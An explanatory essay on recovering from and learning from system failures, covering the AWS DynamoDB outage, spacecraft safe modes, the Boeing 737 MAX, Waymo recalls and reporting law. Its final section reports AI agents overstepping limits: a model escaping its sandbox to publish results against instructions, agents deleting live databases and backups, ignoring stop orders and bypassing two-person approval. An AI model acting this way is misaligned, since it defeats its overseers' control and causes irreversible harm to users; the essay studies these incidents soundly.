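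DynamoDB, an AWS database service, relies on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, to direct users to working machines. A program called the Planner regularly produces plans that list which machines to use. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. On 19 October two of the copies interfered with each other:

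1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but then met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor applied its old plan over the newer one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

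This left DynamoDB's directory entry for the region empty, so users' software could not find the service. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. The automation could not repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand.

The main events were as follows, in Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11.48 p.m. | DynamoDB's directory entry becomes empty |
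| 12.38 a.m. | Engineers identify DNS as the source of the trouble |
| 1.15 a.m. | Temporary measures reconnect some internal services and repair important tools |
| 2.25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information |
| 2.40 a.m. | Users can connect to DynamoDB again, but new rented servers still fail to start |
| 4.14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of the server management system |
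| 5.28 a.m. | New servers begin to start again, though many requests still exceed the limits |
| 6.21 a.m. | A backlog slows the configuration of network connections for new servers |
| 9.36 a.m. | Engineers switch off an automatic function that removes capacity from service |
| 10.36 a.m. | Network configuration returns to its normal speed |
| 11.23 a.m. | Engineers begin to relax the limits on requests |
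| 1.50 p.m. | New servers start normally |
| 2.09 p.m. | Engineers switch the automatic function back on |
| 2.20 p.m. | Services that run customers' software in containers recover |

The database was unavailable for less than three hours, about a fifth of the total disruption time. Most of the disruption came after the database was repaired, while other systems were catching up.

The first of these was the system that manages AWS's physical servers. It holds a lease on each server, a registration that expires unless the system renews it. Renewal depends on the DynamoDB database, so leases expired during the database failure. Virtual servers already in use kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on physical servers without a lease. When the database returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

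This kind of overload does not clear by itself. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 servers need to renew their leases, the system can process 100 attempts a minute, and each attempt expires after 20 minutes. The system renews 2,000 leases in the first 20 minutes. After that, every attempt it reaches has already expired, while the remaining 8,000 servers keep adding new ones. If engineers empty the queue and admit only 100 attempts a minute, no attempt has to wait, and the system renews the remaining 8,000 leases in 80 minutes.

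AWS calls what happened "congestive collapse". It also fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the system stayed stuck after the database failure that triggered it had ended. AWS had no established recovery procedure, so its engineers worked cautiously. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied the queues. All the servers had leases 74 minutes later.

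The lack of a procedure is surprising because AWS had dealt with such failures before. The four AWS outages that Huang and colleagues list include one on 20 September 2015 that affected the same database service in the same part of the United States, described in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*. In May 2025, five months before the new outage, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), written partly by people at Amazon, proposed using mathematical models, simulators and test services to predict when a service is vulnerable. After the outage, AWS said it would build tests of the lease recovery process and adjust its limits on incoming work according to the length of the queue.

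AWS then put new servers into service before their network connections were ready, so automatic health checks sometimes failed on working equipment. The load balancers, which share out traffic among servers, lost machines after a failed check and regained them after the next successful one. This extra activity slowed the health checks, and the slowdown triggered an automatic failover that took still more capacity out of service. The engineers restored the capacity by switching the failover off. They switched it on again more than four and a half hours later, soon after the servers had recovered. Until then, AWS had less automatic protection against a real failure in part of the region.

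The engineers also deliberately operated Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, at reduced capability. They held back work that could wait so that requests needing an immediate answer would go first. By 2.15 p.m. they had gradually lifted the restriction and cleared the backlog.

### Recovery from spacecraft safe mode

Spacecraft records suggest roughly how often a system has to wait for people to restore normal operation. Imken and colleagues (2018) studied 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, about 11 per spacecraft. The records begin with Galileo, launched in 1989 (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, 2019). Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019) gives a 60% chance that a spacecraft enters safe mode within 200 days. At a constant rate, that would mean one entry about every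 seven months.

Imken and colleagues measured each recovery from when the craft entered safe mode to when it resumed normal operations. The total includes the wait for the next scheduled contact with Earth, the investigation, the correction and the time a command takes to reach the craft. If engineers contact a craft once a week, they learn that it has entered safe mode three and a half days later on average. Daily contact would reduce this delay to half a day, shortening the average recovery by three days even if diagnosis took just as long.

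The study cannot show whether teams resume too early. A second safe mode soon after a recovery could reveal that the recovery was hasty, but the study's model leaves out cascading events, in which one safe mode leads to another. Pujari and colleagues concede that the model's assumption of independent events may not be realistic. The records list some causes as "unknown", which suggests that teams sometimes return a craft to work without establishing what went wrong, or at least without recording it.

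Waiting does more harm to craft with electric engines, which produce little thrust and may need to run for weeks or months at a time. Safe mode switches the engines off, and *Statistical Analysis of the Role of Invariant Manifolds on Robust Trajectories* (2024) explains that the lost thrust can seriously harm or even end a mission unless its planners have allowed for it. In the simulations in *Robust Halo Orbit Stationkeeping Under Missed Thrust Events and Maneuver Execution Errors* (2026), craft whose engines could deliver short, strong bursts needed more propellant to correct their orbits when recovery took longer. For a craft with weak engines in an orbit between Earth and the Moon, the longer recovery times left no workable way to correct the orbit.

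Some missions also have a fixed deadline. According to Encyclopedia.pub, NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its closest approach to Pluto, and lost some scientific data but met nearly all its objectives. A two-week investigation would have ended after the encounter.

### Resuming early or late

An early restart may bring back the same failure if nobody has found the cause. A late one prolongs the loss of service and may leave users stranded. Suppose that the cause has a 50% chance of still being present when a system stops, and that each hour of investigation halves this chance. If a second failure does as much harm as 20 hours without service, the expected costs, measured in hours of lost service, are:

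| Hours of investigation | Chance that the cause remains | Expected cost of a second failure | Total, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 25% | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 13% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.2 | 6.2 |

Three hours is the best wait here. If a second failure were ten times as harmful, the best wait would only double, to six hours, because each hour of investigation removes so much of the risk. If a second failure did no more harm than two hours without service, the company should resume at once.

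Investigations rarely progress this evenly. If one stalls with a 25% chance that the cause remains, waiting longer delays the restart without reducing the risk. The calculation also puts an injury and a late parcel on the same scale. A company should be reluctant to weigh them this way when it gains from restarting early but a cyclist might be hurt.

Restarting in stages makes the choice easier. A company that first sends out 5% of its vehicles exposes far fewer people to a second failure and learns something about the cause. But a small trial can miss a failure that occurs only under heavier load. AWS's server management system, for example, would probably have renewed a few hundred leases without difficulty. Success at 5% therefore does not show that the full load is safe, and operators also need to pause and check at each larger stage.

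Stranded users put pressure on a company to resume service early, but the company can sometimes help them without resuming. A passenger in a stopped robotaxi needs a safe way out and another ride, and staff can arrange both while the fleet stays parked. Customers of a failed database have no alternative unless they keep a copy elsewhere, so the case for restoring the database quickly is stronger.

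AWS restored the database within hours but kept the faulty automation, the Planner and the Enactors, disabled worldwide. It said it would correct the defect and add protection against incorrect plans before using them again. This follows the advice in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* to validate a correction before the corrected part returns to service, and users could use the database while AWS worked on the correction. The drawback is that the automation also redirected traffic when hardware failed, which people generally do more slowly.

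## Learning from failures and preventing recurrence

Restoring a service, as AWS did with its database, is a separate job from preventing a recurrence. A company can easily neglect prevention once the service is running again.

The DEOS Project, the Japanese research effort behind IEC 62853, built its life cycle model around this separation. The model has two cycles that both begin and end in ordinary operation. In the failure response cycle, people and software prevent a failure they foresee, limit one that has happened, restore the service and analyse the cause. In the change accommodation cycle, stakeholders agree on a change, developers build and test it, and the organisation explains it to the people affected.

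The analysis of the cause links the two cycles. If a delivery vehicle parks because its distance sensor froze, an operator can restart it and send it to the depot within minutes. If the analysis then shows that the vehicles need a correction, a change accommodation cycle begins, which may take months. Meanwhile, the restored service continues, often at reduced capability.

Users therefore don't have to wait for a finished correction, but the arrangement also reduces the pressure to produce one. Once parcels are arriving again, few people outside the engineering department will ask about the sensor. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that before driverless vehicles go into service, people need confidence in how the vehicles will adapt to later changes. To give them that confidence, a company would have to set up its process for making corrections before the first failure.

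### From a report to a checked correction

Restarting the vehicle with the frozen sensor would erase the memory that holds the false distance, so the vehicle has to save its log first, even if the operator wants to restart it immediately. Engineers also need logs from vehicles that did not stop. If they search these logs for sensors that repeated a reading four times, one short of the number that triggers the emergency stop, they may find vehicles with a weakness that nobody had reported.

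If a connector comes loose because the supplier changed the clip that holds it, tightening the connector will get that vehicle back on the road, but fixing the problem with the clip can protect the whole fleet. Moving the self-test from the depot to a bumpy road might also catch other loose parts.

Before testing a new clip, the engineers should make the old one fail. If the old clip holds when they shake a vehicle for an hour, the same test cannot show that the new clip is better. They also have to check that the new clip doesn't cause other problems, such as cracking the sensor's housing in frost because it is stiffer, and then fit it to a few vehicles before the rest.

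Many companies would close the report at this point, before anyone knows whether the correction has worked. Suppose the fault used to stop a vehicle somewhere in the fleet once a month on average. Three months without a stop after the correction would be good evidence of some improvement, because there would be only a 5% chance of this if the fault were unchanged. To show with the same confidence that the correction prevents at least 70% of the stops, the company would need ten months without one.

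The months also have to be comparable. Ten months without a recurrence are not very convincing if the company kept its vehicles off rough roads during that time.

### How much a correction removes

Engineers who correct every failure they have seen might expect that only the failures they chose to leave alone will remain. Larry Crow, a statistician who worked on the reliability of US Army equipment, developed a projection in the early 1980s that is less optimistic. He divided failures into modes, each a particular way of failing, and estimated the failure rate after the corrections as

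r = λ_A + Σ(1 − dᵢ)λᵢ + d̄h.

Here λ_A is the combined rate of the modes the engineers leave unfixed. For each corrected mode i, λᵢ is the observed rate and dᵢ is the share of that rate that the fix removes. d̄ is the average of these shares, and h is the rate at which new modes are still appearing when the test ends.

Suppose that a fleet has 7 failures per 1,000 hours. Modes that the company has decided to tolerate cause 1 of them, and the modes it corrects cause the other 6. Each fix removes 70% of its mode's rate, and new modes are appearing at a rate of 2 per 1,000 hours. The projection is then

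1 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.2.

The rate falls from 7 to 4.2, not to 1.

The last term is 1.4, rather than the 2 failures expected from the unseen modes, because the observed 6 already accounts for those modes on average. A mode that happened to occur often during the test looks worse than it is, and across all the modes this excess roughly equals the rate of those that did not occur. The seen modes therefore really cause about 4 failures, and the unseen ones cause 2. The fixes reduce the 4 to 1.2 and leave the 2 unchanged, so the total is again 1 + 1.2 + 2 = 4.2.

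Even perfect fixes would only bring this fleet's figure down to 3. Raising the average d to 0.9 would bring it to 3.4, and testing longer, until new failure modes appear half as often, would bring it to 3.5. The company would therefore gain about as much from looking for unknown failures as from improving its fixes.

Studies of military equipment put the average d, the fraction by which a fix reduces a failure mode's rate, at about 0.7, and reliability engineers often use this figure when they have no data of their own. Before a release, engineers usually estimate d by judging their own or a colleague's work, so the estimate may well be too high. Measuring d after the release takes a lot of data. If a failure mode occurred 20 times in the 10,000 hours before a fix and 5 times in the next 10,000, the best estimate of d is 0.75, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3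 to 0.9.

### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX took off from Bali with a newly fitted angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A program called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. With help from a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail and flew on to Jakarta.

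The captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed, and a warning light. According to the Indonesian investigators, the entry left out the stall warning, the nose-down movements and the switches that had solved the problem. Mechanics worked on the listed faults and released the aircraft. The next morning it crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, and all 189 people on board died.

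Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise this kind of failure as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a procedure, and respond within about four seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the alarms that a false sensor reading also sets off. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

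Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive that required airlines to add a description of the symptoms to the flight manual and tell crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. The directive did not mention MCAS by name. Boeing began to redesign the software while the aircraft stayed in service.

In December, the FAA estimated that the uncorrected software would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, assuming that only about one crew in 100 would respond wrongly. Given the directive, the FAA judged the risk acceptable for the months until Boeing finished the correction.

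The evidence that crews would fail only one time in 100 was poor. Of the two crews known to have faced the failure on Lion Air's aircraft, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot. At that rate, the chance of at least one crash in two such flights would be about 2%. Neither crew had seen the new instructions, so the comparison isn't exact, but that means the FAA was relying on a few paragraphs in a manual to greatly reduce the failure rate.

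On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after take-off. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the directive instructed. By then the stabiliser was pushing the nose down hard, and the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still at take-off power. The pilots could not turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. They appear from the flight data to have switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

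American and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew handled the aircraft's speed. They may be right, but a correction is weak if it works only when a crew manages speed well during several simultaneous alarms. The directive left the fault in place and relied on crews to contain it under conditions in which Bainbridge would expect them to do badly.

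The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March and let it return to service in November 2020. The revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. The crew therefore has to do much less than the directive required.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes in 2026 despite a software correction and several restrictions. In US law, a recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns the cars and can update them remotely, so a recall doesn't require taking them to a garage. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers events in the spring. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the documents the company filed in November.

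| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
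| 16 June | It begins to update the software |
| 25 June | It begins to resume freeway driving |
| 29 June | All its driverless cars have the update |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes, followed by a first restriction |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files the new recall |

The spring failures had at least two causes. In April, the cars did not recognise signs at the ramps. In May, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned closures might not have helped in May. The June update made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one.

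The autumn incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The November recall covers Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it filed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and it is keeping its cars off freeways everywhere until it has one. A second recall on the same day followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for the second recall on 6 November.

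The California DMV's order barring Waymo from freeways dates from 11 November, not October. The DMV gave that date to Engadget (*Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026), and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) confirms it, adding that the order became public on 17 November. The DMV cited three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November and another that tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on 6 November. The three cars near Burlingame are separate from the three incidents of 9 November. Waymo may not operate or test on the state's freeways until it demonstrates that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

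Cars entered closed lanes again three days after the first autumn restriction began. A narrow restriction works only if the company already knows which conditions lead to the failure. Keeping all cars off freeways prevents this failure whatever its cause, so it is the better interim measure when the cause is unclear, though passengers lose a useful part of the service.

The incidents also came in clusters. The 13 in spring fell on only three dates, probably because cars that encounter the same closure tend to make the same mistake. To check a correction, engineers should therefore count closures encountered rather than miles driven, and treat seven cars failing on one evening as closer to one failure than to seven. Clustering also gives the company a chance to intervene. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so they could presumably also close a ramp to the whole fleet as soon as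 one car drives past the cones.

Two other Waymo recalls had similar problems. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again too early, and that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the recorded violations came after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo restricted driving in such conditions the same day, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) gave no final remedy, and NHTSA told the company to amend the report with one.

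### Why engineers meet the same failure again

For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre. The department supports about 15 missions and is responsible for checking the quality of safety-critical software.

All ten engineers had encountered the same types of problem more than once. None described a formal process for identifying lessons from failures, and some considered fixing the bug to be the lesson. Eight said that writing down lessons was informal and up to the individual, and half said that nobody documented lessons at all. The department had bug records and a wiki, but these were mostly useful to people who already knew what to look for.

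In practice, the department relied largely on one person's memory. All of the engineers said they asked the same senior colleague for help. That colleague described one questionnaire for reflecting on failures and another for applying the lessons to new designs. No other interviewee mentioned either questionnaire, and the colleague admitted that people did not use them as they should.

One engineer said a problem came back after somebody had fixed it, because the group never discussed the fix and others did not know about it. The same engineer complained that colleagues solved each case separately when they needed a general solution. In Crow's terms, such a fix has a high effectiveness factor (d) for one program but a d of zero for the next project, which contains the same mistake.

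Five further interviews, in defence, health care, manufacturing and the car industry, had similar findings. One engineer said that his organisation had too few staff to write documentation. Another said that actions agreed after a failure were recorded in a wiki or an email, but did not know whether anyone checked that they were carried out.

Anandayuvaraj and colleagues attribute the recurring failures to the lack of a structured process, and most of the engineers agreed. The interviews make this plausible but cannot establish it. Every group the researchers studied worked informally, so they had no group with a structured process for comparison, and nobody counted how often failures recurred. The lead author was an intern at the centre, and two of the ten interviewees were co-authors, though their only role in the analysis was to give feedback on it.

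Engineers can preserve a lesson better in an automatic test that tries to reproduce the old failure every time somebody changes the software. The test still works after everyone who remembers the failure has left. Longer reports would probably not help much, since engineers who don't read the present wiki are unlikely to read a bigger one. Because somebody has to know how to reproduce the failure, a test suits a wrong calculation better than a bad assumption about pilots.

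### Duties to report

Lawmakers have given companies several duties to report failures outside the organisation:

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025 | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | A crash while the automated system was driving or shortly afterwards | Five days for the most serious crashes, monthly for others |
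| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes an injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

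The NHTSA order and SB 53 already require incident reporting. Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems and probably has little practical effect until the EU's postponed rules for those systems apply.

NHTSA's order has the clearest trigger for reporting, since a company can rarely dispute that a crash happened. But it doesn't cover failures that end without a crash. None of Waymo's 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes involved a collision, so the order did not require Waymo to report them. It also doesn't require a report when a car passes a school bus while children are boarding, unless there is a collision.

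Recall law fills part of this gap. Companies must report a safety defect even if they have already corrected it, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Waymo had finished updating its cars months before it recalled their software over collisions with chains and gates. However, the duty begins only when a company concludes that it has a defect, which it may not do after the first few incidents. California's new vehicle rules also broaden the data that companies must report, according to the California DMV.

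To decide what counts as a reportable incident, a developer under SB 53 has to judge whether a model has escaped its control, and a provider under Article 73 has to judge whether its system probably caused the harm. The European rule allows an incomplete first report, which is sensible because the cause is seldom clear within days. It also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. An operator in a hurry to restart a failed system could easily break this rule by erasing the evidence.

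The rules differ in who can learn from a report. NHTSA publishes crash data, so competitors and researchers can look for patterns, although companies can ask it to withhold some details. California keeps individual SB 53 reports out of public records and will publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. This protects trade secrets and security details, but a developer could repeat another's failure months before the summary appears.

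None of these duties requires a company to show that its correction worked. Article 73 comes closest, since it requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under recall law, companies report how many vehicles have received the remedy. A software update soon reaches every vehicle, as the school bus update did, so this count can be complete even if the cars drive no better. It would be useful to require a second report after a set number of miles, giving the number of similar incidents before and after the update.

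### Corrections that add faults

Changing a system can make it worse. Boeing added MCAS to correct how the MAX's larger engines affected its handling at high angles of attack. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin and colleagues examined samples of post-release fixes to large operating systems and judged at least 15% to 24% of them incorrect. About 43% of the incorrect fixes led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems.

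Whether a fix is worthwhile depends on how often the original fault causes failures. Suppose a fault causes one failure in 100,000 hours, and a fix prevents 70% of these failures. If one fix in five introduces a fault that causes five failures in 100,000 hours, the average fix prevents 0.7 failures and adds 1 over that period. The company should then leave the fault alone unless its tests catch at least 30% of the new faults. If the original fault caused ten failures in 100,000 hours, the fix would prevent 7 and add an average of 1, so the company should clearly go ahead.

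This objection assumes that all failures are equally harmful. A fix that prevents one death every 100,000 hours is worth making even if it causes several more parcels to arrive late. The objection therefore justifies leaving some minor faults alone and releasing corrections in stages, but not leaving a dangerous fault in service. Companies can often restrict the system's use while they test the correction, as Waymo did with flooded roads, and a restriction is usually less likely than new software to add a fault.

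### Blame and silence

People may hide failures if reporting them leads to punishment. Since 1976, American aviation has addressed this by letting pilots report confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but crimes and accidents do not qualify.

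Evidence from hospitals also suggests that fear reduces reporting. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that those with better leadership recorded more medication errors. Nurses there were probably more willing to admit mistakes, though eight units are too few to confirm this.

If this is right, a company cannot use the number of staff reports to check whether a correction has worked. The number might fall because the failure has stopped or because a manager's anger has discouraged staff from reporting, and it might rise because staff have started to trust the process. Automatic logs are a better measure, since a vehicle records a frozen sensor even when the failure would embarrass someone.

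Rules that protect pilots who admit mistakes don't have to protect companies that conceal dangers. Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its reports, and a rule that excused this would have protected the company and harmed the public. Regulators can punish a company more severely for failing to report an incident than for the incident itself. SB 53 partly follows this approach. It sets fines of up to a million dollars for violations, including late or missing reports, and protects employees who disclose serious risks.

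Removing blame is unlikely to be enough to prevent failures from recurring. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues emphasise other obstacles at the space centre: lack of time, staff turnover, scattered records and informal working habits. Even if an engineer there freely admitted a mistake, another team could still repeat it.

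## AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, such as an email account, a database or a command line. (The remote agents at robotaxi companies are people.) Parking a faulty delivery vehicle usually ends the immediate danger, but stopping an AI agent only prevents further actions. It doesn't recall messages the agent has sent or restore files it has deleted.

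OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. An unreleased OpenAI model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions called for a public post. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and published the results. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. This did little harm, but if the post had contained customers' medical records, closing it would not have undone the disclosure.

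People also cannot read as fast as agents act. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. A person who spent 30 seconds on each action would have needed about 147 hours to read them all.

A single task can go wrong even faster. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Nobody could have opened the log in time to intervene.

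### A database migration stopped halfway

Suppose a delivery company asks an agent to move 100,000 customers' addresses from an old database table to a new one. For each batch of 1,000 customers, the agent copies the addresses in a new format, deletes the old entries and emails the customers asking them to check the result. After 60 batches, an operator notices that the new addresses lack flat numbers and stops the agent.

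The old table now holds 40,000 customers and the new one 60,000. The ordering website still reads the old table, so most customers seem to have no address. The website worked before the migration and would have worked after a correct one, but it doesn't work while the migration is only partly done. If the operator had stopped the agent in the middle of a batch, some customers might also have had entries in both tables.

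Halting was still right, because the agent would otherwise have damaged another 40,000 addresses. But the database may still finish a command it accepted before the agent stopped. The order to stop also has to reach the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a manager at Meta who watched an agent delete emails from her inbox and could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 emails.

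The operator can also withdraw the agent's credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give it access to the database. This works even if the agent ignores the order to stop or has started copies of itself. But it fails if the agent has obtained other credentials, and it can stop other programs that share the withdrawn ones. It also prevents the agent from cleaning up, so somebody else needs access to do that.

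A third response is to restore a saved state. If the company saved the database at 2 p.m., the agent stopped at 3 p.m. and customers place 20 orders a minute, restoring the whole database would erase 1,200 orders. Staff could instead load the saved copy on a separate machine and take only the missing addresses from it, after checking which customers had moved since 2 p.m. Neither method recalls the 60,000 emails. A backup is also useful only if the agent cannot delete it, and at PocketOS the agent deleted the backup.

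Databases can group changes into a transaction, which they apply either completely or not at all. If the agent made the whole migration one transaction, stopping the migration would automatically return the tables to their original condition. But the database might have to keep other programs from changing those addresses for an hour, and it would still have no control over the emails.

### Compensating actions

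Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed this problem of long jobs in their 1987 paper *Sagas*. A saga divides a job into short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. For each one that the system may need to undo, the designers prepare a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, so that the full sequence is either

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

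or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

Other programs can use the database between steps, so they may already have acted on a result that the system later cancels. A compensation therefore undoes the intended effect of a step but doesn't necessarily restore the database to its previous state. For example, a refund returns a customer's money but doesn't delete the original payment.

For the migration, the designers might prepare these compensations:

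| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the addresses to the new table | Delete the copies | Nothing, if no other program has used them |
| Email the customers | Send a correction | Confusion, and replies to the first email |
| Switch the website to the new table | Switch it back | Parcels already on their way to the wrong flat |
| Delete the old table | None without a separate copy | Lost addresses |

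The table suggests a better order, in which the agent copies everything first and deletes the old table only after a person has checked the new one. The website then keeps working wherever the operator stops the agent. Every step before the deletion leaves the migration in a safe state, and the change requires no new technology.

Compensations can fail too. If one correction email in 1,000 fails, 60 of the 60,000 customers will not receive it. The software should record which compensations succeeded and repeat the rest, but only if repetition is harmless. A second refund costs money, unlike a second correction email, which is only annoying.

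Some actions have no adequate compensation because they affect someone outside the system. Wang and colleagues report that an agent exploring a gym's booking software removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent replied that it could not restore the member's place.

### What 695 incidents have in common

Wang and colleagues took their examples from two public collections of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records. They searched for agent products, an "agentic" label and words in the titles, then checked 950 candidates against news reports. They kept the 695 cases that involved a real agent and an actual failure that arose between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

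Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped similar breakdowns into failure modes, and revised the groups more than 16 times. They then sorted the remaining incidents, allowing each to have more than one failure mode. They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent led while a person delegated, approved or observed.

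| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role: people don't know that it is an AI, or whom it represents | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility: users can't see what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control: users can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
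| | Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention: people see the failure too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to regain control does not work | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority: old permissions carry over to new purposes | 44 | 28 |
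| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but their consequences differed. A chatbot that goes beyond a request may produce an unwanted picture, while an agent may spend money. One journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

The table cannot show how common each failure is, because reporters choose which incidents to cover and companies rarely publicise those they catch internally. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about frequency for this reason. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so newer products may account for part of the difference. The definition of high autonomy includes acting between human checks, so it is to be expected that 54 of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention" involved high autonomy.

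Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that the search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 incidents across the collections. All 23 fitted the existing modes, but with a sample that small, up to 12% of the missed incidents could need a new mode.

### Controls between full delegation and switching off

Users need ways to limit what an agent will do, stop it while it acts and reverse what it has done. Wang and colleagues found that the available controls were mostly all-or-nothing. When a Figma design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company disabled the whole feature because it had no narrower control. Users who regained control of an agent generally did so outside the interface they had used to instruct it.

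Written instructions do not reliably limit what an agent does. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database after he had told it to make no changes. A model's response to such an instruction also depends on the rest of its task, whereas a read-only credential makes deletion impossible.

Even a technical limit can fail if the agent inherits a person's permissions. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to a live service. Its coding agent Kiro had an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the second approval and take a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues add that people who approve many requests can start approving them without reading them, much as Bainbridge would expect.

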